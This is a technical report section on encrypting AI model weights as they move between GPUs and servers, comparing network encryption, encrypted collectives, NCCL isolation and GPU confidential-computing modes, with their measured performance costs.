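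Ultra Ethernet is a newer RDMA transport that competes with RoCE. The Ultra Ethernet Consortium's *Ultra Ethernet Specification v1.0.2* (2026) includes an optional security layer, so a NIC can meet the specification without offering encryption. The layer's only cipher is AES-GCM with 256-bit keys. According to *Ultra Ethernet's Design Principles and Architectural Innovations* (2025), the layer adds 28 or 32 bytes to each packet, under 1% of a 4,096-byte payload.

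Keys reach an Ultra Ethernet NIC in three steps:

1. The NIC's kernel driver asks a privileged process on the host for a key.
2. The process gets the key from a key management system.
3. The driver loads the key into the NIC.

The key can be raw or wrapped (encrypted under another key). An administrator of the host can copy a raw key and use it to decrypt traffic recorded elsewhere. A wrapped key prevents this if only the NIC can unwrap it. NVIDIA's *Networking ConnectX-8 Firmware Release Notes* describe a similar mode for all of that NIC's encryption engines. Even with a wrapped key, an administrator can read the weights from the job's memory.

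Ultra Ethernet groups endpoints into secure domains whose members share key material, from which a NIC can derive each sender's key. This keeps key storage small in a job with thousands of nodes. However, an intruder who extracts a domain's raw key from one node and taps the network could read traffic between other nodes in the domain. Each job should have its own domain so that such a leak can't expose another job's weights.

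Semiconductor Engineering's *Securing Terabit Ethernet For AI* argues that none of MACsec, IPsec and Ultra Ethernet's security layer is enough on its own. This is reasonable for a whole data centre, where switches also exchange control traffic with each other. For weights alone, encryption between NICs covers every link, and MACsec adds little beyond hiding the IP addresses.

### What is available in 2026, and how fast it runs

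| Method | InfiniBand | RoCE |
|---|---|---|
| MACsec | No, it is an Ethernet standard | Yes, if the NICs and switches support it |
| IPsec | No | Yes, on some NICs |
| PSP | No, it runs over IP | Some NICs accelerate it, but the operator must check that this includes RDMA |
| Ultra Ethernet security | No | No, it belongs to a separate transport |
| sRDMA | Research prototype only | Research prototype only |
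| Encryption on the CPU or GPU | Yes | Yes |

Product descriptions can obscure whether encryption works on InfiniBand, Ethernet or both. At Hot Chips (2025), a conference on chip design, NVIDIA presented the ConnectX-8 as a NIC for either 800 Gb/s InfiniBand or two 400 Gb/s Ethernet ports, and listed line-rate encryption without specifying which network it applied to. NVIDIA's user manual lists IPsec, MACsec and PSP, which are all designed for Ethernet or IP. An operator who needs encryption on InfiniBand should confirm with NVIDIA that the card supports it, or else plan to encrypt on the CPU or GPU.

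Published speeds fall into two groups, slower prototypes from researchers and faster figures from vendors:

| Source | Where encryption happens | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| *Securing High-Performance Data Transfers* | CPU, for packets sent over UDP | 40 Gb/s NIC, with unacceptable losses for payloads above 128 bytes |
| *RoCE BALBOA* | Programmable chip on the NIC | 100 Gb/s |
| NVIDIA | NIC, with IPsec or PSP | Up to 800 Gb/s |
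| Rambus | Circuit design for Ultra Ethernet chips | Up to 1.6 Tb/s |

The prototypes in *Securing High-Performance Data Transfers* and *RoCE BALBOA* are evidence only about speed, because both use AES in ECB mode, which encrypts each 16-byte block separately under the same key. Identical blocks produce identical ciphertext, so an observer could tell which parts of a model stayed the same between two transfers. ECB also has no authentication tag to detect changes made to the data in transit.

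NVIDIA says that traditional network encryption often struggles beyond 100 Gb/s and that its own NICs encrypt at up to 800 Gb/s. Rambus sells its design to chip makers, so its figure describes a component rather than a working cluster. Neither company's figure is an independent measurement of encrypted RDMA at 400 Gb/s.

Before buying, an operator can measure how much encryption slows RDMA traffic by running `ib_write_bw` on all eight NICs at once, in both directions, with encryption off and then on. The operator should also send a buffer with a recognisable pattern while a switch mirrors the port. If the pattern appears in the captured packets, the NIC is not encrypting RDMA traffic, even if the encryption policy is active for ordinary traffic.

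### Encrypting on the CPU

Software encryption works on any network. Asad and Grunseid (2026) report in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* that one core of an Intel Xeon 6767P reaches about 13.9 GB/s with AES-GCM and 256-bit keys. A 400 Gb/s NIC carries 50 GB/s, so encrypting its outgoing traffic takes 50/13.9 = 3.6 cores, or four in practice. Eight such NICs carry 400 GB/s and need 28.8 cores, or 29 in practice.

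*CryptMPI* (2020) notes that AES-GCM decrypts at about the same speed as it encrypts, so incoming traffic needs as many cores as outgoing traffic. Together they take 58 of the 128 cores in a server with two of these processors.

Host memory bandwidth would probably run out before the CPU cores did. The GPU writes each outgoing byte to host memory, the CPU reads it and writes it back as ciphertext, and the NIC reads the ciphertext. At 400 GB/s, these four passes need 1,600 GB/s of memory bandwidth unless the CPU's caches absorb some of them, but such a server has roughly 800 to 1,000 GB/s. This route also puts plaintext weights in host memory.

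Encrypting on the CPU is therefore a poor choice for fully sharded training, which moves weights at every step, but it suits occasional transfers much better. Encrypting 1 TB takes 72 seconds on one core, or 9 seconds on eight. If a weight refresh sends the same data to many inference servers, the trainers can encrypt it once under a key that all the servers share. If the trainers encrypt the parts separately, each server then decrypts only the part it needs.

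### Encrypting on the GPU

Encryption on the GPU keeps plaintext out of host memory and off the PCIe path to the NIC, but it uses GPU time that the model could otherwise use. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* estimates the computation needed to encrypt all 900 GB/s of an H100 GPU's NVLink traffic. At 75 operations per byte, this is about 3% of the 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations per second that the GPU can perform.

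That total is for the GPU's matrix units, which can't run AES. The estimate is a rough guide to the overhead of dedicated encryption circuits, but encryption in software would have to use the ordinary integer units, which are about a hundred times slower. By the same count, encrypting 50 GB/s, the output of one 400 Gb/s NIC, would occupy roughly a fifth of those units.

A GPU can encrypt many blocks in parallel, and it can also calculate the tag in parallel. The tag is a polynomial in the ciphertext blocks, so a program can calculate separate parts of it at the same time and then combine them. *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (2025) is therefore too pessimistic in describing this calculation as inherently sequential.

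The key is a weaker point because it normally reaches the GPU over the same PCIe bus as everything else. Someone who records the bus when a job starts could obtain both the key and the weights as they load. Protecting the key on the bus requires the GPU's confidential computing mode.

### Collectives that can carry ciphertext

A communication library can copy data without decrypting it, so encrypted weights can pass through any operation that only moves them. Operations that add numbers need either plaintext or an encryption scheme that allows addition on encrypted data.

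| Operation | What the library does | Can it carry ordinary ciphertext? |
|---|---|---|
| Send and receive, broadcast, all-gather, all-to-all | Copies | Yes |
| Reduce, reduce-scatter, all-reduce | Adds | No |

Supercomputing researchers have tested this with MPI, an older standard for communication between processes. *Performance Evaluation and Modeling of Cryptographic Libraries for MPI Communications* (2020) describes two MPI libraries with built-in AES-GCM, one for Ethernet and one for InfiniBand. The encrypted collectives, which only copy data, are broadcast, all-gather and two forms of all-to-all, in which every rank sends a different piece to every other rank. Encryption adds 28 bytes to each message, 12 for the nonce and 16 for the tag, which is negligible for the 27.3 MB piece of a layer in the earlier example. The researchers left the problem of getting keys safely to every rank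 for later work.

With NCCL, a job could do the same by having each rank encrypt its piece, all-gather the ciphertext as raw bytes, and decrypt what it receives. All of NCCL's staging buffers then hold ciphertext, so the weights stay encrypted in transit even if a small message passes through host memory or NCCL falls back to TCP.

Most of the cryptographic work is decryption by the receiving GPUs. When 64 GPUs in eight nodes gather the 140 GB model, each GPU encrypts only 2.19 GB but has to decrypt about 138 GB. The eight GPUs in a node together decrypt 1,102.5 GB, nine times the 122.5 GB that enters the node over the network. Each GPU can instead decrypt an eighth of the incoming data and pass the plaintext to the other seven over NVLink, so the node decrypts incoming data only once.

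Gradients are harder to encrypt because the GPUs have to add them. In a ring, every GPU would need to decrypt the running total, add its own numbers and encrypt the result for the next GPU. NICs that encrypt traffic can handle the encryption and decryption without any change to NCCL, since the GPUs at both ends work with plaintext. If the job encrypts above the library instead, it can replace the reduce-scatter with an encrypted all-to-all and have each GPU decrypt and add the pieces it receives.

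Naively replacing the ring with an all-to-all puts much more data on the network. For gradients of total size M, a ring over 64 GPUs sends about M out of each node, because the GPUs in a node combine their gradients first. In an all-to-all, each of a node's eight GPUs sends seven-eighths of its array to other nodes, for a total of 7M per node. Adding the gradients inside each node before exchanging encrypted sums between nodes cuts this to seven-eighths of M.

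Reductions inside switches, such as NVIDIA's SHARP, raise the same problem. *Scaling Distributed Machine Learning with In-Network Aggregation* (2019), which describes such a system, suggests that operators might leave training traffic unencrypted in return for the speed. That is a bad trade for a run that starts from a public model. The paper also suggests decrypting inside the switch, which it expects to be costly, or using homomorphic encryption, which allows arithmetic on ciphertext.

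Chrapek, Khalilov and Hoefler (2023), in *HEAR*, built the last of these for all-reduce. Each rank hides its number by adding pseudorandom noise, with arithmetic that wraps around at a fixed limit. Suppose the limit is 100 and four ranks hold 5, 2, 7 and 1:

| Rank | Number | Noise | Sent to the switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 60 | 65 |
| 1 | 2 | 83 | 85 |
| 2 | 7 | 12 | 19 |
| 3 | 1 | 94 | 95 |

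The switch adds the last column and gets 264, which wraps around to 64. The noise adds up to 249, which wraps around to 49. The ranks can calculate the noise from their keys, so they subtract 49 from 64 and recover the true total, 15, without revealing it to the switch.

HEAR reaches about 80% of the network's normal throughput, and each rank stores only six keys however many ranks there are. Encrypted integers take up no more space than the originals. Gradients are usually floating-point numbers, for which the user has to trade off message size, precision and security. Chrapek and colleagues also point out that Paillier, the homomorphic scheme suggested in the 2019 paper, at least doubles the size of the data. Adding inside a switch saves at most half the traffic, so Paillier would cancel that saving.

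### Taking NCCL out of the trusted computing base

Encrypting the weights before they reach NCCL might seem to remove everything below that point from the trusted computing base. It does remove the switches and cables, which only ever receive ciphertext. The other components depend on what else they can reach:

- The NIC no longer has to carry plaintext, but a compromised NIC could ignore its own access rules and read the model directly from GPU memory. It leaves the trusted computing base only if the IOMMU and PCIe access controls confine it to the ciphertext buffers.
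- Kernel drivers can read the memory of every process on the machine, so encryption in the job's process does not protect the weights from them.
- NCCL normally runs in the process that holds both the weights and the key, and a malicious version could copy either.

Keeping plaintext weights from NCCL therefore requires running it in a separate process. The model's process would encrypt a shard into a GPU buffer reserved for ciphertext. A second process, under a different user account, would run NCCL with access only to that buffer. On the receiving node, NCCL's process would fill a similar buffer, and the model's process would decrypt the data into its own memory.

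This separation could fail in two ways. CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform, shares GPU memory between processes in whole blocks, so sharing a small ciphertext buffer might also expose part of the model stored in the same block. Making each shared allocation a multiple of 2 MiB prevents this. NCCL's process could also deliver an old or misplaced piece with a valid tag. To catch that, the tag should also cover the training step, the layer and the sender's rank, all of which AES-GCM can authenticate without encrypting.

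Running NCCL in a separate process from the model would require changes to PyTorch, which normally loads NCCL into the training process. It would also slow the job, because two processes on one GPU take turns by default. The model's process would still contain PyTorch and everything else the job imports, so the change is most worthwhile for an operator who has already cut down that other code.

### Smaller and formally verified libraries

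An alternative to isolating NCCL is to replace it with less code. Microsoft's MSCCL++ has a thin bottom layer of basic operations, such as writing data to another GPU's memory, signalling that the data is there, and waiting for a signal. Of the two layers above it, one runs custom algorithms written in a small language and the other copies NCCL's interface.

Shah and colleagues designed MSCCL++ for speed and portability. They report collectives up to 5.4 times as fast as those of existing libraries but make no claim about security. The design's shared bottom layer could still help auditors, who would have one piece of code to examine instead of each application's custom version.

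An inventory that listed only the size of that layer would be misleading. A job that uses the NCCL-compatible interface also runs the code above the layer, and a job that uses the basic operations directly needs its own GPU code, which may have had no outside review. Like NCCL, MSCCL++ runs in the model's process.

Formal verification, a mathematical proof that a design has stated properties, offers stronger evidence than a low line count. *TNIC* presents a NIC architecture with a small verified core that provides two properties. Transferable authentication lets a receiver prove to others who sent a message, and non-equivocation prevents a sender from giving different receivers conflicting versions of the same message. These properties protect distributed systems against machines that send false messages, but neither keeps a message secret, so a verified TNIC could still carry weights in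 plaintext.

No verified replacement for NCCL seems to be in general use. The encryption code is a more practical target for verification because it is small and has an exact specification. EverCrypt, an open-source cryptographic library, includes a verified version of AES-GCM for CPUs. An operator could use it for weight refreshes, where the CPU is fast enough. The proof covers only the cipher, so the code that chooses nonces and hands out keys would need separate review.

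## Using GPU confidential computing across many GPUs

Confidential computing (CC) mode is designed to stop whoever runs a server from reading the weights in its memory, which network encryption does not do. It keeps the plaintext from the host's kernel, its hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines) and anyone tapping the PCIe bus. Within one server it reduces speed only slightly, but between servers it blocks GPUDirect RDMA, the fast path described so far. Weights then have to pass through host memory, at about a fifth of the speed.

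### What CC mode protects

The job runs in a confidential virtual machine (VM), whose memory the CPU encrypts with keys that the host never holds. Intel calls its version of this TDX, and AMD calls its version SEV-SNP. The GPU belongs to that VM alone. The set-up, as Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, describe it, goes roughly as follows:

1. The GPU boots in CC mode and runs only firmware that NVIDIA has signed.
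2. NVIDIA's driver, inside the confidential VM, agrees on a session key with the GPU's firmware.
3. The GPU produces a signed report of its identity, firmware and settings. The customer checks this report and a similar one from the CPU, a step called attestation.
4. If both reports pass, the GPU accepts work, and the model's owner can send the VM the key that decrypts the model files.

CC mode also blocks some ways a technician might access the GPU. Servers have a small management computer with its own network connection, which gives administrators access to almost everything in the machine. CC mode limits the GPU to reporting little more than its health to that computer, and disables the JTAG port that engineers use for debugging.

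The weights are still plaintext to any code that runs on the GPU. In Hopper and Blackwell data-centre GPUs, the protection for weights in memory seems to come mainly from access controls and from the memory being inside the GPU package, where a bus tap can't reach it, although Asad and Grunseid describe the weights as encrypted in GPU memory. NVIDIA's RTX PRO 6000 has its memory chips outside the package, and it encrypts the traffic to them.

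The software inside the VM, including its kernel, the GPU driver, PyTorch and NCCL, also stays in the trusted computing base. CC mode won't help against an attacker who gets code into the job through an open TCPStore, because that code runs inside the protected area. Nertney and Mandakolathur also treat sophisticated physical attacks and denial of service as out of scope.

### How data crosses the bounce buffer

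The CPU normally stops devices, including a confidential VM's own GPU, from reading the VM's private memory. The VM and GPU therefore exchange data through a bounce buffer, a region of host memory accessible from outside the VM. To send data to the GPU, the driver encrypts it with AES-GCM and writes the ciphertext to the buffer. The GPU's copy hardware fetches the ciphertext, checks its authentication tag and decrypts it into GPU memory. Data leaving the GPU goes through the same steps in reverse. Each side keeps its own message counter, so a replayed message fails the check.

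The host can read the buffer but finds only ciphertext there. The price is speed, which depends heavily on the size of each copy. Asad and Grunseid measured these rates on one B200, a Blackwell GPU:

| Size of each copy | Speed |
|---|---|
| 4 KB | 0.13 GB/s |
| 64 KB | 1.86 GB/s |
| 256 KB | 4.93 GB/s |
| 1 MB | 7.21 GB/s |
| 16 MB | 9.41 GB/s |
| 64 MB | 9.64 GB/s |

Each GPU's encrypted session runs on one CPU core at a time, so extra threads don't speed up transfers. With 16 threads, the transfer speed to the GPU fell from 10.2 to 5.4 GB/s. Using more GPUs does increase the total transfer speed, because each has its own session.

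Elsewhere in the same paper, the transfer speed to the GPU is 3.5 GB/s with CC mode and 51.6 GB/s without it. The paper doesn't explain why the first figure differs from the 10 GB/s above. An older encryption library is one possible cause. NVIDIA's operations guide for confidential computing (2025) recommends OpenSSL 3.5.0 or newer because it uses faster CPU instructions. An operator should measure the speed on the installed system before planning around either number.

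### Three modes with different treatment of NVLink

Published statements about NVLink in CC mode seem to contradict one another because they describe different modes:

| | Single GPU | Protected PCIe | Blackwell multi-GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU generation | Hopper or Blackwell | Hopper | Blackwell |
| GPUs in one confidential VM | 1 | 8, with all four NVLink switches | Up to 8 |
| Traffic between CPU and GPU | Encrypted | Encrypted | Encrypted |
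| Traffic over NVLink | None | Plaintext | Encrypted |
| GPUDirect RDMA | No | No | No |

Whether NVLink traffic is encrypted depends on the GPU generation. NVIDIA's August release notes (2025) describe it as unencrypted, but this refers to Protected PCIe on Hopper. Asad and Grunseid, who write that it is encrypted, tested Blackwell. Multi-GPU support on Blackwell also depends on the software version. The release described in the August notes supported Blackwell only with one GPU per VM, although Nertney and Mandakolathur described the multi-GPU mode in the same month. By July 2026, NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* listed its HGX B200 and B300 servers as supporting up to eight GPUs with encrypted NVLink.

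The single-GPU mode suits models that fit on one GPU. A server can run several single-GPU VMs at once, but their GPUs can't access each other's memory. If a model were split across these GPUs, its data would have to pass through host memory, even between neighbouring GPUs.

Protected PCIe gives one VM every GPU and every NVLink switch in the server, so no other tenant shares those links. Someone with physical access might still tap them. A reply in the NVIDIA developer forum thread *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode* confirms this and calls the mode an explicit trade of security for performance. It adds that NVLink analysers are probably hard to get, that fitting one would probably require modifying the circuit board, and that the tap might disturb the signal enough for the user to notice. These obstacles should make such attacks rare, but they don't rule out a well-funded one. The risk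 is greatest in fully sharded training, where NVLink carries the weights themselves.

Protected PCIe has other limits that affect an inventory:

- NCCL is the only GPU communication library that NVIDIA supports in this mode, which leaves out the separate transfer engines that many weight-refresh systems use.
- CUDA's older method of sharing GPU memory between processes doesn't work, so NCCL can't use the path that its logs label `P2P/IPC`.
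- The August 2025 release can't replace its encryption keys while the VM runs. If a session exhausts its supply of nonces, transfers fail and the application crashes. The operator has to restart the VM to get new keys, which a long training run should plan for.

All three modes also block the multicast functions that NVLink SHARP needs, so NVLink switches can't add gradients for the GPUs.

### The cost inside one server

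Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which, judging by its name, seems to have an interest in showing that this protection doesn't slow workloads much. Their method is careful, though. They used one server with two Intel Xeon processors and eight B200 GPUs, and ran each workload with CC mode on and then off, keeping the disks, model files and GPUs the same. They did not test whether the protection works or measure start-up, attestation or transfers between servers.

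| Workload | Slowdown in CC mode |
|---|---|
| Serving MiniMax-M2.7 (229 billion parameters) on 4 GPUs | 1.5% |
| Serving the same model on 8 GPUs | About 3% |
| The same on 8 GPUs, with answers of only 256 tokens | 14.4% |
| Serving a small model on 1 GPU with unmodified software | 34 to 39% |
| Training on 8 GPUs with 16-bit numbers | 10 to 13% |
| Training on 8 GPUs with 8-bit numbers | 24% |

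The first two figures are medians of five runs per setting, but most of the other serving results come from single runs, which vary a good deal. Two single comparisons of the eight-GPU setting gave 4.8% and 1.1%, so differences of a few points between rows mean little.

Much of the serving overhead comes from sending commands to the GPU, not from moving data. Each time the CPU gives the GPU work, CC mode adds about 12 microseconds, because the command also travels encrypted. A model that needs 185 commands for each step of text generation therefore takes about 2.2 milliseconds longer per step. CUDA graphs can avoid most of this delay by recording the commands once and submitting them together. In a synthetic test, this cut the time per step from 2.41 to 1.04 times the normal figure. The large loss in the fourth row had a related cause. CC mode made the GPU wait while the CPU read back each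 new token. Moving this copy to a separate thread reduced the loss to under 1% in tests with another model.

NVLink encryption causes most of the remaining slowdown. On four GPUs, NCCL's all-reduce ran at 156 GB/s with CC mode on and 185 GB/s with it off. The paper's table lists this as a 10% loss, but it is about 16%. All-to-all fell from 149 to 130 GB/s, a 13% loss that the table also lists as 10%. The larger losses fit the rest of the table better, since copies by the GPU's ordinary processors lost 18% and copies by its dedicated copy hardware lost about 11%. Losing multicast may also have slowed all-reduce, if the run without CC mode used it.

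These results provide little evidence about moving weights, because none of the workloads gathered sharded weights at every step. A loss of 11 to 18% is a reasonable first estimate for an all-gather inside one Blackwell server, but someone should test it.

NVIDIA's own test gives similar results for serving. On a B300 server running the 397-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model, CC mode reduced throughput by 1.0 to 7.5% across 14 combinations of load and prompt length, with an average loss of 3.9%. NVIDIA advertises 98% of normal performance, which only two of the 14 combinations reached.

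### Why an earlier study found far larger losses

*Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, from the University of Southern California, reports that plain data-parallel training on four GPUs took 8.68 times as long on average in CC mode. Training the language model GPT-2 XL took 41.6 times as long.

The researchers had no hardware encryption for GPU-to-GPU traffic because NVIDIA had not released the driver, so they wrote their own GPU encryption programs and added them to each transfer. They compared this emulation with a real H100 in CC mode, and the running times differed by at most 16%. That test used only one GPU, so it couldn't measure how fast NVIDIA's hardware would encrypt NVLink traffic. The measurements on B200 GPUs are much better evidence of that speed.

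The study's count of encryption steps is still useful. A ring all-reduce over n GPUs has 2(n − 1) rounds, and in each round every GPU encrypts one piece of data and decrypts another. If a training step contains k all-reduces, each GPU therefore performs 4k(n − 1) encryptions and decryptions. GPT-2 XL needed 142 all-reduces per training step, so with four GPUs, each GPU performed 4 × 142 × 3 = 1,704 of these operations per step.

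Sending fewer, larger messages reduces that total. PyTorch's `bucket_cap_mb` setting controls how many megabytes of gradients to collect before each all-reduce. Raising it to 400 cut the number of transfers from 145 to 9 and the four-GPU slowdown from 41.6 to 3.03 times. Larger messages should also help wherever encryption adds a fixed overhead to each message, including in the bounce buffer.

Fully sharded training took 21% longer with encryption on two GPUs. The paper attributes the smaller slowdown to less data per exchange, but a test with two GPUs and a small model is weak evidence of how much encryption would slow a job on 64 GPUs.

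### CC mode blocks GPUDirect RDMA

NVIDIA's November 2025 operations guide lists GPUDirect RDMA as unsupported. The August release notes list it among the features that are incompatible with CC mode, separately from those that a future release might enable. Asad and Grunseid found in 2026 that turning on CC mode blocks GPUDirect RDMA outright.

CC mode is meant to keep the host from reading plaintext weights. The NIC is outside the protected area, so a GPU that answered its reads would send those weights to a device the host may control.

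RDMA between servers remains possible in principle, but only from host memory that the VM has shared. A chunk of a weight shard would then travel from GPU A to GPU B as follows:

1. GPU A encrypts the chunk and writes the ciphertext to the bounce buffer on its server.
2. The driver in A's confidential VM decrypts it into the VM's private memory.
3. Software in the VM encrypts the chunk again, with a key that it shares with B's VM, and puts the ciphertext in shared memory where the NIC can read it.
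4. A's NIC sends the ciphertext, and B's NIC writes it to shared memory on the other server.
5. B's VM decrypts the chunk, encrypts it once more for GPU B and places it in B's bounce buffer.
6. GPU B fetches the chunk and decrypts it.

CC mode encrypts data between each GPU and its VM, but it does not provide the encryption in step 3. If the VM copied the chunk into shared memory without encrypting it, the plaintext weights would be exposed to the host and the network, and NCCL doesn't encrypt what it sends by RDMA. Encryption in the NIC would not protect the weights from the host, which could already read the plaintext in shared memory. Either the VM has to encrypt the data before copying it there, or the job has to encrypt it on the GPU before it leaves.

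NCCL's TLS option covers the first of these if the job falls back from RDMA to TCP sockets. It is slow, but it may be the simplest way to connect two confidential VMs. An operator should test it before relying on it, because CC mode also changes how host memory works. Programs can't register ordinary host memory with the GPU, and when they request pinned memory, they get memory that the driver moves back and forth through the bounce buffer. Software written for normal servers may therefore run slowly or fail.

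### How much slower the detour is

At about 10 GB/s per GPU, the bounce buffer carries a fifth of the 50 GB/s that one 400 Gb/s NIC can send. Eight GPUs reach 80 GB/s, so moving 1 TB takes at least 12.5 seconds, compared with 2.5 seconds at full NIC speed. The 12.5-second figure assumes large copies and perfect overlap between the steps. If the software moved NCCL's usual 512 KiB slots one at a time, each GPU would get nearer 6 GB/s and the transfer would take about 21 seconds. At the paper's lower figure of 3.5 GB/s, it would take 36 seconds.

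Whether this matters depends on how often the weights move:

- **Weight refresh.** A transfer of 12.5 seconds every five minutes takes up about 4% of the time, even if all other work stops. Many operators could accept that.
- **Fully sharded training.** For the 140 GB model on eight nodes, each node has to receive 122.5 GB in every full gather. This takes 0.3 seconds over the NICs and 1.5 seconds through the bounce buffers. A ring also sends as much as it receives, and if both directions share one CPU core per GPU, the time doubles to about 3 seconds. A training step usually needs two gathers, plus the exchange of gradients.
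- **Pipeline stages on separate nodes.** Activations for 8,192 tokens came to 134 MB in the earlier example, which takes about 13 milliseconds at 10 GB/s. The weights never leave their node.

The last arrangement suits CC mode best because only activations use the slow path. It also limits what a compromised node can take. Servers that send KV caches to each other can't limit their use of the slow path this way, because each request requires moving a large amount of data quickly. Asad and Grunseid expect that kind of serving to be harder in CC mode but didn't measure it.

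CPU use is modest by comparison. Sending 80 GB/s takes eight cores for the GPUs' sessions and about six more to encrypt the data for the network. Receiving requires a similar amount of work.

### How TDISP would bring the NIC inside

The bounce buffer exists because the CPU has no way to trust a device. The TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP) is a standard that gives it one. "TEE" stands for trusted execution environment, the general name for protected areas such as a confidential VM. In outline, a VM admits a device like this:

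1. The VM asks the device for signed evidence of its identity and firmware.
2. The device locks its settings so that the host can't change them.
3. The CPU and the device turn on Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE), which encrypts PCIe traffic in hardware.
4. The VM accepts the device, and the CPU then lets it read and write the VM's private memory directly.

If the GPU and the NIC joined the same VM, the NIC could again read GPU memory directly. Asad and Grunseid expect GPUDirect RDMA to become available on such a platform. The GPU, the NIC and the CPU would all have to support the protocol, and any PCIe switch between them would have to pass the encrypted traffic through.

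With support for the GPU alone, data could move between the GPU and the VM at full PCIe speed, but the VM would still have to encrypt it for an untrusted NIC. Doing so for eight NICs at full speed would take the 29 CPU cores per direction calculated for CPU encryption.

Trusting the NIC also enlarges the trusted computing base. Today a flaw in a ConnectX card's firmware can't expose weights from a GPU in CC mode, as long as the VM encrypts what it sends. Under TDISP, the same firmware could read the plaintext. Attestation would show which firmware version the card runs, but not whether that version has flaws. The card would also have to encrypt the traffic it sends, which would make IPsec and similar methods useful again.

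Nertney and Mandakolathur list TDISP as an option for Blackwell GPUs with a compatible CPU, firmware and driver, but also call it a future alternative. It was not yet available on the system that Asad and Grunseid tested in June 2026. An operator buying servers for this purpose should ask to see TDISP working with the exact NIC, because the GPU may support it even if the rest of the machine doesn't.

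### Vera Rubin protects the rack

NVIDIA's newest platform, Vera Rubin NVL72, extends the protected area from one server to a whole rack. NVIDIA describes a single security domain of 72 GPUs, 36 CPUs and the links between them. In CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72*, an NVIDIA representative says the protection covers the CPU, the GPU and "the NVLink domain".

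This removes the detour for many serving jobs. Kimi K3 takes up 5.6 TB at two bytes per parameter, or about 78 GB on each GPU in a 72-GPU rack. That is less than half of the 183 GB that Asad and Grunseid found usable on a B200. A rack can therefore hold a complete copy of a very large model and run it over encrypted NVLink. The weights have to enter the rack only when the service loads or refreshes them.

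Large training runs need many racks, and NVIDIA's description doesn't mention RDMA between them. The operations guide rules out GPUDirect RDMA but is older than the platform. Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* mentions end-to-end encryption at up to 800 Gb/s as a feature of DOCA, NVIDIA's networking software, which it describes separately from confidential computing. Encryption on the network card doesn't show that the card is allowed to read a protected GPU's memory.

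It is best to plan as if RDMA between racks in CC mode is unsupported until NVIDIA lists it as supported. A buyer can ask whether the rack's attestation includes the NICs, and whether plaintext weights pass through any memory outside the protected domain on their way to another rack.

NVIDIA launched Confidential Bare Metal on 21 October 2026, according to 新浪网's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026). It lets developers of frontier models run them on dedicated servers that belong to a cloud provider or another company. The developer operates and verifies the software on the server, and the hardware's owner stays outside the trusted area. This suits a lab that rents whole clusters, but NVIDIA's product page doesn't state whether GPUs in this mode can use GPUDirect RDMA.

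### What AMD offers

AMD's role in confidential computing is clearest for its CPUs. SEV-SNP can provide the confidential VM for an NVIDIA GPU. AMD has also proposed an extension, SEV-TIO, that would let such a VM admit trusted devices, much as Intel's TDX Connect would.

Confidential computing support in AMD's CPUs doesn't protect weights in AMD's GPUs. A confidential VM could keep its own memory secret while the weights were in plaintext on the GPU, the xGMI links and the path to the NIC. It is unclear which of AMD's data-centre GPUs, if any, can join a protected domain with several other GPUs. An operator with an AMD cluster should ask AMD exactly which GPU model, driver and firmware support this, and whether the protection covers xGMI. Without that confirmation, the inventory should list the host's kernel and hypervisor as able to read the weights.
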